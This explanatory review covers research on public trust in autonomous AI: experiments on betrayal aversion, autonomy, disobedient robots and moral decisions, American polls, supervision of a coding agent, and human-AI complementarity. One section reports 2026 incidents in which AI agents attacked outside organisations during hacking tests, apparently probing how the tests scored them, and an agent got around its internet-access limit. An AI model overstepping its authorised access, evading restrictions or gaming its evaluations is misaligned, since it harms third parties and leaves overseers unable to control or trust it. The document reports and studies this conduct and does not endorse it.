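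0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × (8 − B).

If B is £1, this comes to £12.60, and the agentic program is more attractive than the plain one. If B is £4, it comes to £11.70, and the plain program is more attractive. Vanneste and Puranam conclude that a machine's success in the Turing test could coincide with a fall in trust.

A theory that allows trust to rise or fall is hard to refute by measuring trust alone, so a better test isolates one part of the theory. For example, *From AI to Probabilistic Automation* gave 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI systems, with or without humanlike wording, some of which implied agency. Overall, the humanlike wording made people no more likely to trust a system. The systems' apparent ability may have raised trust as much as fear of betrayal lowered it, but a simpler explanation is that the wording hardly mattered, as Hou and colleagues found with articles about AI.

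*Do we trust social robots* offers partial evidence for the claim that an agentic system's own trustworthiness matters more. People played an economic game in which they could trust a partner with money, and the partner sometimes promised to be trustworthy. A promise from a humanlike robot raised trust only among people who saw the robot as very similar to a human. A promise from a real person had a similar effect, but one from a computer box did not. People seem to give weight to a machine's promise only when they think of the machine as someone who can keep it. However, the researchers could not randomly assign people to see the robot as humanlike, and people who saw it that way may already have been more trusting.

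### Do people fear betrayal by a machine?

Kormylo and colleagues, in *Till Tech Do Us Part*, tested betrayal aversion in an experimental financial market. Participants could delegate to an expert adviser, either a human or an algorithm, with the same risk of betrayal from each. Betrayal aversion made people significantly less willing to delegate to the human, which lowered their later earnings by 20%. The researchers found no betrayal aversion towards the algorithm, and no loss of earnings.

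*Rage Against the Machine or Humans?* (Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo, 2025) used a trust game, in which one player decides whether to trust another who can then betray them. The other player was either a human or a machine that made each move with the same probability as humans did. The risk of a bad result was therefore the same with either, but only the human could choose to betray. Participants trusted the human less, even after the researchers accounted for participants' beliefs about how others would behave and their dislike of unknown odds. Facial-expression software also detected more anger towards human partners while participants were deciding.

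These results fit the theory in one respect, since humans have the most agency and provoked the most betrayal aversion. But they count against betrayal aversion as an explanation of why people mistrust AI, because in both experiments it gave people a reason to prefer the machine.

A defender of the theory could reply that the machines were too simple, since a machine that copies the frequencies of human choices has no will of its own. The theory also predicts that people will react differently to a machine that seems to have intentions than to one that doesn't, but both experiments compared a machine with a human. People might, for example, feel betrayed by a chatbot that had talked with them for months before giving them bad advice.

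Research on discrimination is consistent with the betrayal experiments. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023), Bigman and colleagues found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, though the victim loses as much either way. This was because people were less inclined to think that the algorithm had a prejudiced motive.

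### When ChatGPT decides for the other player

People behaved quite differently when ChatGPT made decisions for another person. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play five two-player games for money. In each pair, ChatGPT could make one player's decisions, either because it was randomly assigned to do so or because that player had delegated them. Both players still received the money, so treating ChatGPT badly also hurt the person it was playing for.

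The table compares people's behavior when they knew a human had made their partner's decision with their behavior when they knew ChatGPT had made it.

| Behaviour | Human decided | ChatGPT decided |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the partner in a trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in a stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Chose the most popular answer in a coordination game | 69% | 60% |
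| Average offer in an ultimatum game | 4.81 | 4.53 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. In the stag hunt, both players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to share some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything.

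In *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026), participants rated the AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than humans and expected less kindness from it. According to the paper, they were mostly mistaken. ChatGPT usually made generous choices, and in every game except the coordination game, the losses came from people withholding trust. Tailoring ChatGPT's decisions to the other player's answers to personality questions didn't help, and people who had used ChatGPT before reacted no better than others.

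Participants trusted the machine more than a human in Delle Foglie and colleagues' study but less in Dvorak and colleagues' study, most likely because they expected different behavior from it. Delle Foglie and colleagues' machine copied human choices, so it was exactly as trustworthy as people are, and the only difference left was that a human can betray. Nobody told Dvorak and colleagues' participants how ChatGPT would choose, and they feared it would treat them badly. When people are free to form their own expectations of a machine, those expectations seem to matter more than betrayal aversion.

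When people did not know whether ChatGPT or a human was deciding, they behaved much as they did towards a human. This result is harder to explain, because they expected others to delegate to ChatGPT. People did delegate about 41% of decisions in these games. If people had distrusted that share as much as they did when they knew ChatGPT was deciding, trust would have fallen by about 5 percentage points, but Dvorak and colleagues found no such drop in people's behaviour.

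The experiment's design may partly explain this result. Where ChatGPT's role was open, each player made one choice in case a human was deciding and another in case ChatGPT was. Asking for both choices may have prompted players to treat the human and ChatGPT differently. In everyday life, people dealing with an AI agent rarely have to say at the same moment how they would treat its owner.

### Autonomy as a threat

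People may also mistrust autonomous machines because such machines seem to threaten humanity, or what makes humans special. Films and novels about AI often combine autonomy with sentience, the capacity to feel, so it is unclear whether autonomy or sentience alarms people.

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, separated autonomy from sentience in four experiments with 2,702 American adults. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to present a chance result as a prediction. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary assistant that does calculations and summarises information. In the autonomous version, Corion turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room, then gave up its calculations to read about wind and heat. In the non-autonomous version, it stayed off until someone turned it on. The sentient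 version felt intense pleasure at the breeze, and the non-sentient one felt nothing.

Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with statements about AI, for example that it may harm future generations. Autonomy raised these ratings in all three experiments that varied it, while sentience raised them in only one of three.

Autonomy had a consistent but small effect on perceived harm. In the first experiment, describing Corion as autonomous raised its perceived autonomy from 12 to 75 out of 100, but raised perceived harm by only about half a point on the seven-point scale. In the largest experiment, with 1,451 people, autonomy accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in perceived harm. Autonomy never significantly changed support for banning advanced AI.

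The one experiment in which sentience raised perceived harm did not mention autonomy. Its effect was about as large as that of autonomy in the first experiment. But people who read that Corion had feelings also rated its autonomy 37 points higher, so they may have feared a sentient Corion partly because they assumed that it was independent. The later experiments described both qualities, and there sentience had no detectable effect on perceived harm. (They also took place after the release of ChatGPT, which Pauketat and colleagues mention as another possible reason for the change.)

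An earlier paper, *Can We Control It?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017), compared people's reactions to robots that could disregard human commands and robots that only obeyed. According to Pauketat and colleagues, autonomy made robots seem a greater threat to human uniqueness, identity, safety and resources. It also made people more negative about robots in general and more willing to halt research on them. The Corion experiments, by contrast, found no effect on support for bans.

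In both experiments, autonomy meant more than working without approval. Złotowski and colleagues' robots could refuse an order, and Corion dropped its work to pursue an interest of its own. An agent that buys the ticket its user asked for does neither, so the experiments are better evidence that people dislike machines with their own goals than that they dislike machines that carry out a task unsupervised.

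People don't always object to autonomy. In *Robocalypse?*, an experiment on mixed feelings about robots, participants rated a robot's behaviour as more socially acceptable in the high-autonomy version (an average of 4.99) than in the low-autonomy version (4.54).

Pauketat and colleagues did not measure trust. Someone can believe that AI may harm future generations and still let an assistant do their sums.

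### Objections to machines making moral decisions

Some decisions seem to call for a person, even if a machine is good at making them. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray reported nine studies of moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. People objected to machines making these decisions even when the outcomes were good, so bad outcomes cannot be the only reason for their objection.

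Bigman and Gray explain this aversion by suggesting that people think machines can neither fully think nor feel. To them, a machine that decides whether a patient should have a risky operation has no idea what it would be like to die or to lose a child. If Bigman and Gray are right, people should accept machines more when they seem to have more of a mind. Bigman and Gray tried making a machine seem more able to feel, making it seem more expert, and limiting it to advice. Some of these changes showed promise, but the aversion was hard to eliminate.

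This explanation and the theory of perceived agency have conflicting implications for developers. A more humanlike machine should reassure people if they object because machines have too little mind, but worry them more if they fear betrayal. Both explanations could be right if people want a moral decision-maker to have feelings but not plans of its own.

*Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs Because of Algorithms' Consequentialist Decision Strategies* (Dietvorst and Bartels, 2022) offers a different explanation. It found that people expect algorithms to maximise some measured outcome, such as the number of lives saved, and dislike this way of making moral trade-offs. People also objected to human employees who had been trained to maximise outcomes, and a lack of mind can't explain that objection because those employees could think and feel. People might therefore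 object less to a machine that followed rules about fairness or consent, whether or not it seemed to have feelings.

Language models can give moral reasons that people find convincing. In *Attributions Toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni and colleagues asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without telling them which were which. The participants rated GPT-4's as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy. People who think that machines reason badly about morality may therefore change their minds when they read what a recent model writes. But GPT-4 only evaluated other people's behaviour and made no decisions, and the raters did not know that a machine had written its evaluations. People could admire its reasoning and still not want it to make moral decisions, such as who gets a kidney.

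### Does losing control reduce trust?

People feel less in control when a machine can act too. In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, Ciardo and colleagues (2020) had people do a task alone or alongside a robot that could also act. Participants felt less control over the outcome with the robot than alone, even when they acted successfully and the robot did nothing. A passive air pump that affected the task in the same way did not reduce their sense of control. These results help explain mistrust only if feeling less in control also lowers trust.

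In *The Influence of Robot Autonomy on Sense of Control and Trust*, Woźniak, De Tommaso and colleagues (2026) measured participants' sense of control and their trust in robots in four online experiments. Participants chose a box for an on-screen robot to collect, and each box was worth points. Some robots could disobey. A helpful robot disobeyed to get the participant a better result, while another kind disobeyed but got the same result. Afterwards, participants played a trust game with the robots.

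People generally trusted robots more when their disobedience helped than when it made no difference. The exception was a robot that tried to prevent losses but did so unreliably. Both kinds of robot disobeyed, so the comparison shows that people care what a robot achieves by disobeying, but it doesn't show that they prefer a helpful disobedient robot to an obedient one. *Robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*, a summary of the research on Woźniak's website, reports that trust "did not simply drop as autonomy increased" across four robots that ranged from fully obedient to fully independent.

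Trust was unrelated to perceived control overall. The *Supplementary Materials S3* for these experiments give 14 correlations between the two, one for each kind of robot in each experiment. Only two were significant (0.46 and 0.36), both for robots that disobeyed to no benefit. People may mind losing control mainly when they get nothing in return. However, the experiments were too small to rule out a modest link, because even a correlation of 0.26 was not significant.

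Trust was more closely related to whether people thought the robot was working against them. In two of the four experiments, participants who rated a helpful robot as more competitive trusted it less (correlations from −0.33 to −0.39). Participants also disagreed about how cooperative the helpful robots were. Their ratings formed two clusters, so some people apparently saw the robots as partners and others saw them as rivals.

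### Removing the operator or the request for approval

*Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust* (Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether autonomy itself causes mistrust by changing only what people believed about a robot's independence. The study used Pepper, a humanoid robot, in a house adapted for research. The researchers told 16 people that the robot was acting independently and 17 that a human operator was controlling it. An operator controlled it in both cases.

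The participants pretended to be checking on a friend's home. Pepper asked them for identification, invited them to play sudoku and to dance, and asked them to feed the friend's cat. If they showed it two bottles for the cat's water, it recommended the one labelled "diluted cleaning solution". Of the 16 participants who thought Pepper was autonomous, 13 showed their identification and 13 filled the bowl. Of the 17 who knew about the operator, 12 showed their identification and 11 filled the bowl. Chance could easily explain these differences.

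The two groups also gave Pepper similar ratings for reliability, ability and ethics. The only significant difference was in sincerity, which people rated higher when they thought the robot was autonomous (6.36 against 5.16). If autonomy caused mistrust, one would expect the opposite. Those who thought a person in another room was controlling the robot may have wondered why that person was speaking to them through it. But with 33 participants and four such ratings, the one significant result may be due to chance, and Fallahi and colleagues could have missed a fairly large effect on the other three.

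The other simple test removes the request for approval. In Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues' *Balancing automation and control* (2026), about 450 employed adults in Germany used a chatbot to request a business trip. For one group, the chatbot submitted the request as soon as it had enough information, while for the other it first showed the details and asked for confirmation.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the chatbot, or in how transparent, useful or easy to use they found it. A test that combined all the ratings found a barely significant difference (p = 0.047). Participants answered questions about whether the chatbot was trustworthy and whether it would take advantage of the user, so trust here covered morality as well as performance.

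This is only weak evidence that approval doesn't matter. People who had confirmed the request felt no freer to decide how to do the task than people who had not, so the confirmation step may not have given them much sense of control. The trip was also imaginary, and the chatbot did only what participants had come to ask for. Whether people like being asked also doesn't tell us whether approval prevents mistakes.

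### Which explanation fits best

Autonomy itself explains little of the mistrust in these experiments. Telling people that a robot was independent did not noticeably lower their trust in it, and a large change in how independent Corion seemed made AI seem only slightly more harmful. The evidence that losing control causes mistrust is even weaker, because people can feel they have lost some control without trusting the machine less.

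Expected harm explains the mistrust better. Dvorak and colleagues' participants withheld trust because they expected ChatGPT to be selfish, and Woźniak and colleagues' participants trusted robots more if the robots had used their independence to help. People felt most threatened by robots that could refuse orders, an ability that suggests a robot might do harm and that nobody could stop it. Moral decisions are the main exception, since people object to machines making them even when the result is good.

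Unpredictability is hard to separate from expected harm, because someone who can't predict a system can't rule out that it will harm them. The coordination game separates the two better than the other games. Both players earned more if they picked the same item from a list, such as the same planet, so neither could gain by cheating. But people picked the most popular answer less often when they knew ChatGPT was choosing for their partner. Uncertainty about what ChatGPT would pick can explain this, while selfishness can't. Petrova reports that ChatGPT did seldom pick the most popular answer. Across all the games, people who found AI decisions harder to predict also lost more by playing against ChatGPT.

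People may still trust a robot that disobeys them and earns them extra points, even though it is less predictable than an obedient one. An earlier meta-analysis that Fallahi and colleagues cite found that people tend to trust robots more when they are more autonomous, but that unexpected behaviour by a highly autonomous robot can severely damage trust. Unpredictability probably damages trust most when people have reason to think the surprise could be bad for them.

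Approval and control may matter more when the stakes are high than they did in these experiments, where no participant could actually lose a cat or miss a meeting in Munich. Someone who lets an agent spend their savings might care a great deal about being asked first, even if they expect it to choose well, because one bad purchase could be impossible to undo.

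## Trust in AI agents outside the laboratory

The stakes were low for participants in the experiments on autonomy, but higher in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking ability, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its own account, the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test scored them. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, and disclosed a fourth incident in September.

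OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around a limit on its internet access during training, and OpenAI announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

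### What Americans told pollsters that autumn

Three American polls included questions about AI soon afterwards. Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,202 adults on 24–27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, interviewed 2,140 on 24–28 September (2.9 points). ABC News, the *Washington Post* and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,545 on 9–13 October (2 points), though they put some questions to only half the sample.

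The results come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

| Poll | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Future AI as a threat to human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
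| Quinnipiac | AI's effect on their day-to-day lives | 53% more harm than good |
| AP-NORC | Pace of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| AP-NORC | Keeping AI under human control, as a government priority | About 80% extremely or very important |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | AI's effect on society | 57% bad, 42% good |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | Risk of AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% high |
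| ABC/Post/Ipsos | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high |

Quinnipiac's headline was that 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival, while ABC News reported that a third saw a high risk of extinction. These findings are closer than they look, because Quinnipiac's figure includes people who were only somewhat concerned, which is a reasonable response to even a small risk of a terrible outcome. The 38% who were very concerned are a better match for ABC's 33%.

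Wording may also explain why two polls disagree about harm. Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops* reports a survey by Bentley University and Gallup in which only 39% said that AI does more harm than good. But just 9% said the opposite, so about half gave neither answer. A question that pushes people to choose a side will get more of both answers.

People can be wary of AI without wanting to get rid of it. A September poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

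### Fear of agents, of other people and of companies

In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 52% of Americans feared people misusing AI and 33% feared AI acting on its own. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were "much more worried about AI being used by people to do harm to others".

Many poll questions mix the two fears. Someone who sees a high risk of "AI hacking secure computer systems" may be thinking of an agent that breaks in without being told to, as at Hugging Face, or of a criminal who tells an agent to break in. The two problems need different solutions. An agent that always obeyed its user would never attack anyone on its own initiative, but it would also carry out any attack a criminal asked for.

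People may also mistrust AI companies more than AI systems. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the executives of AI companies. In February, YouGov (2026) found that 58% of Americans had little or no trust in AI itself. The comparison is only suggestive, since the polls were seven months apart and asked different questions.

The incidents give people reasons to mistrust both the agents, which did things nobody had authorised, and the companies, which had set up tests that allowed it. This may be part of why 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. But many Americans have little faith in the politicians who would write such rules. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 39% trusted neither.

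### Did the incidents cause the mistrust?

Most of the mistrust predates the incidents. In October 2026, 62% of voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said that AI could get out of control and endanger humankind, about the same share as in August 2025. Government Technology's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity* reports that 58% feared in 2025 that AI could put humankind's future at risk. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that 67% expected AI to have unpredictable consequences that people could not control.

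Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reports a similar result from May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, when 61% of Americans thought that AI could threaten civilisation. The questions differ slightly, and voters are not quite the same group as all adults, so a gap of a few points means little. But a majority of Americans already feared losing control of AI long before any agent attacked Hugging Face.

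Quinnipiac's polls offer a closer comparison. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. In September, after the incidents, it was 53%. The increase therefore came before the incidents, and the polls show no further increase after them. Given the sizes of the two 2026 samples, the true change between March and September could be anything from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three, which rules out a large increase but not a small one.

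Fear about jobs may have contributed to the earlier rise. The share of respondents who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs grew from 56% to 70% over the same 11 months (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). People who became gloomier about jobs could easily have become gloomier about AI in general, though the two trends could also have moved together without one causing the other.

Even when pollsters ask the same question before and after the incidents, it is hard to isolate the incidents' effect. If mistrust had risen in September, the cause might have been the attack on Hugging Face, the warnings from AI executives that month, or the arguments about AI before the midterm elections. And if good experiences with chatbots were making people more trusting at the same time, the incidents could have increased mistrust without changing the total. A yes-or-no question can also miss a change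 in how strongly people feel. Someone who already thought in 2025 that AI could endanger humankind would give the same answer in 2026, even if they had become more certain.

Timing is another difficulty. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys that asked Americans the same core questions, one in February–March and the other from 16 June to 19 July. The second ended the day before OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, so the two surveys can serve only as a baseline. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) says its latest interviews ran from 5 July to 1 August. The researchers could therefore compare people who answered before the news with people who answered after it, though early respondents may differ from late ones in other ways.

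The clearest test would be to have a random half of an experiment's participants read about the incidents. Reading about them would probably have some effect, as articles about AI's dangers did in Hou and colleagues' study, but the effect might fade within weeks, so a poll in October could miss it.

### Differences between countries

Nearly all these polls are American, and opinion elsewhere can be quite different. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) conducted the survey that Everett and colleagues cite, which covered 48,340 people in 47 countries. They report in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies.

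People in emerging economies may expect more from AI, for instance because they hope it will provide medical or legal advice that is otherwise hard to get. They also reported more training in AI. Training could increase trust by teaching people what the systems do well, but people who already trust AI may be more willing to sign up for training. Trust in governments and companies also varies between countries, and people who trust these institutions have less reason to worry about what they will do with AI.

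Some of the difference may come from how pollsters find respondents. Ipsos (2026) interviewed roughly 1,000 adults online in each of 21 countries for Google. An online survey can reach nearly everyone in a country where almost all adults use the internet, but where many don't, it misses a large group who are probably poorer, older and less familiar with AI. Respondents there may therefore be more enthusiastic about AI than the country as a whole.

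Recruitment can also differ within one survey. For an earlier international survey, Ipsos (2025) took its American sample from the KnowledgePanel, whose members it recruits at random. Elsewhere it used online panels and river sampling, which invites people to take part while they browse the web. Differences between Americans and others in such a survey could partly arise because the other samples include more people who like filling in questionnaires. Translation also makes countries harder to compare, because the nearest word for "trust" in another language may be closer to "rely on" or "have faith in". People in some countries are also more likely to agree with survey statements, regardless of their content.

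International averages hide these differences. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence* reports that, on average across 32 countries, 54% of people thought products using AI had profoundly changed their daily lives in the past three to five years. An average like this can stay the same while the share rises in some countries and falls in others.

Surveys have found mistrust of AI companies in Europe as well as the United States. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five Britons were not fans of the big AI companies. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes surveys in Europe and the United States in which people distrusted both AI and the executives promoting it.

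### Using what one mistrusts

Americans' use of AI grew while their opinion of it worsened. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share who used AI every day for personal activities rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% in November, and the share who never used it for them fell from 51% to 38%. Daily use at work rose from 15% to 23%. Over a period that includes these months, more people came to expect AI to do them harm, according to Quinnipiac.

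Some people use AI without trusting it much. In YouGov's February poll, 63% of Americans had used AI and 35% trusted it at least a fair amount, so at least 28% had used it without trusting it that much. Similarly, The Decoder reported that in the March Quinnipiac poll, 51% used AI for research and only 21% trusted the results.

People can use a system without trusting it much, or think that AI is bad for society but useful for writing emails. ABC News found that 57% thought AI was bad for society, while 49% thought it was bad for them personally. People may also be more careful when more depends on the answer. AP-NORC found that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or issue in the midterm elections, but only 10% had used or planned to use it to decide whom to vote for.

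However, caution helps people only if they can tell when they need it. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), only 20% of respondents said it was easy to verify whether information from AI is accurate.

These figures concern AI in general, which most people know as something that answers questions. Letting an agent act is a very different form of reliance from asking a chatbot a question, so records of what people allow agents to do are better evidence about trust in agents.

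### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the use of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Users can approve each action or let the agent proceed without asking, which Anthropic calls auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 used it in more than 40%.

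Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.) This seems at first to contradict the figures on auto-approval, since people who trust an agent more should have less reason to stop it.

Experienced users interrupt agents more than beginners do, although they hand over far more of the work, because approving and interrupting are alternative ways of supervising. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and gets one of them wrong. A beginner who reviews every step in advance approves nine and refuses the bad one, which takes ten decisions but no interruptions. An experienced user lets the agent run, notices the mistake and stops it, so their only decision is to interrupt.

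Experience may also make people better at interrupting, since someone who has seen an agent go wrong in the same way several times can recognise the first signs and step in sooner. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, on which any agent needs more correction. Anthropic found that the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Few of these interruptions seem to reflect a loss of confidence in the agent.

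The agent can also hand control back to the user. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Users who expect the agent to ask when something is unclear have less need to watch every step, but only if the agent recognises when it is unsure.

Auto-approval is weaker evidence of trust than it seems. People may switch it on because they are tired of clicking "yes", much as they accept a website's terms without reading them. The study also compared users with different amounts of experience, and those who found the agent unreliable had probably given up long before their 750th session. Some of the difference may therefore come from who stayed rather than changes in individual behavior. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject, and outsiders can't check the records.

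Independent evidence is thinner and consists mostly of programmers' self-reports. In Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey*, 84% of developers used AI tools or planned to, but more distrusted the accuracy of the output (46%) than trusted it (33%). About half did not use agents or kept to simpler tools. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99 others. These developers valued the time agents saved but kept control over the software's design and checked the agents' output. This fits Anthropic's records, in which people stop approving each step but keep intervening.

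Approvals and interruptions alone can't show whether users' trust matches the agent's reliability. Researchers would also need to know which of the agent's actions were mistakes and how many of those mistakes users caught. An interruption rate of 9% could mean that users caught every mistake, but if the agent went wrong in 30% of turns, they missed most of them. Programmers can also run the code to see whether it works, a check that most people who delegate to an agent won't have. Anthropic published its study in February 2026, before the July incidents, so the study can't show whether those incidents made anyone go back to approving each step.

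## When a person and an AI system decide better together

Supervising an AI agent takes time, and is worthwhile only if the agent and its supervisor together do better work than the agent would alone. Researchers call it complementarity when a person and an AI system together outperform either one alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone call this synergy in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), and distinguish it from human augmentation, which requires only that the pair outperform the person alone.

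Augmentation is much easier to achieve. Suppose a doctor gets 70% of diagnoses right, an AI system gets 80% right, and the doctor gets 75% right with the system's advice. The doctor has improved, but the system alone would have made fewer mistakes. A hospital that only compared doctors with and without the system would miss this. Augmentation can still be the right goal where the law or ethics requires a person to decide.

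### A worked example

Suppose a person and a system answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The person gets 70 right and the system 80, and their errors are independent, so the system is no more likely to be wrong on the questions that the person gets wrong than on the others. On average, the results are:

- both right on 56 questions (0.7 × 0.8);
- only the system right on 24;
- only the person right on 14;
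- both wrong on 6.

The person and the system disagree on 38 questions. The pair's score is the 56 questions both answer correctly plus the number of disagreements they settle correctly. Always following the system settles 24 disagreements correctly, for a score of 80. Choosing perfectly would score 94. Tossing a coin would score 75 on average, which beats the person alone but not the system. To beat 80, the person has to pick the right side in more than 24 of the 38 disagreements, or about 63%.

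This is hard because the person starts each disagreement believing the answer that is more likely to be wrong. If they always stick to their own view, they choose the right answer only 37% of the time.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed over 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. People's first answers differed from the AI system's in about a third of cases. The system was right and the person wrong in 21% of all cases, and the reverse was true in 13%. People adopted the system's answer in only 34% of the disagreements where it was right, but kept their own in 80% of those where they were right. These averages imply that people's final answers were right in about 52% of disagreements, hardly better than choosing between the two answers at random. Always following the system would have made them right in about 62%.

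### How shared errors shrink the gain

It is often too optimistic to assume that the person and the system make errors independently, because some cases, such as a blurred X-ray, are hard for both. In the table, the person's score stays at 70 and the system's at 80, while the number of questions both get wrong varies.

| Both wrong | Disagreements | Best possible score | Share of disagreements the person must settle correctly to beat 80 |
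|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | More than 60% |
| 6 | 38 | 94 | More than 63% |
| 15 | 20 | 85 | More than 75% |
| 20 | 10 | 80 | Impossible |

In the last row, the person is wrong whenever the system is, and so can never correct it.

Shared errors also limit what groups of people gain from pooling their answers. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, participants without AI help were right 67.8% of the time on average. Majority votes among them were right 70.5% of the time, but would have been right 75.6% of the time if their errors had been independent. Shared errors eliminated about two-thirds of the possible gain.

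Berger and colleagues tested a way of combining judgments that doesn't ask people to evaluate advice. A person and an AI system answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. In the worked example, a second person who was also right 70% of the time, with independent errors, would settle 70% of the disagreements correctly and raise accuracy to about 83%. In all ten real datasets, this method was more accurate than giving people advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

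However, the second person settled only about 62% of disagreements correctly, roughly the same as if they had always followed the system. The cases the system got wrong were often hard for people too, and the second person rejected its wrong answers only 47% of the time. The method also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so some of its advantage over advice may come from consulting two people instead of one.

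### Different mistakes, and a way to tell who is right

Complementarity therefore requires that the person and the system make different mistakes, for instance because they have different information, and that the pair have some way of telling who is right when they disagree. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, express the second requirement mathematically. They assume that the pair gives any answer the person and the system agree on. If the system is more accurate than the person, the pair beats both of them exactly when the person's overrides (decisions to reject the system's answer) are right more often than wrong. If the person is more accurate, the same condition applies to their decisions to give way to the system.

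This matches the worked example. The system alone gets 80 answers right. Someone who overrides it ten times, correctly in six cases and wrongly in four, gets 82 right. They would do better still if they overrode it more often with the same success rate.

Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven studies in which medical professionals made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then made a final decision. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

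| Task | Person | System | Together | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Risk of gut bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |

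The pairs achieved complementarity in the top three studies, where the professionals were at least slightly more accurate than the system. The largest gain is the least certain because it comes from seven orthopaedists who looked at 12 X-rays. In five of the seven studies, the researchers simulated the AI system.

Campagner and colleagues report that, in the other four studies, professionals kept their own answer in 59% to 84% of cases where they were wrong and the system was right. This suggests that the professionals overrode the system too readily, although Campagner and colleagues describe these studies as a "dominance trap", in which a strong system discourages people from correcting it.

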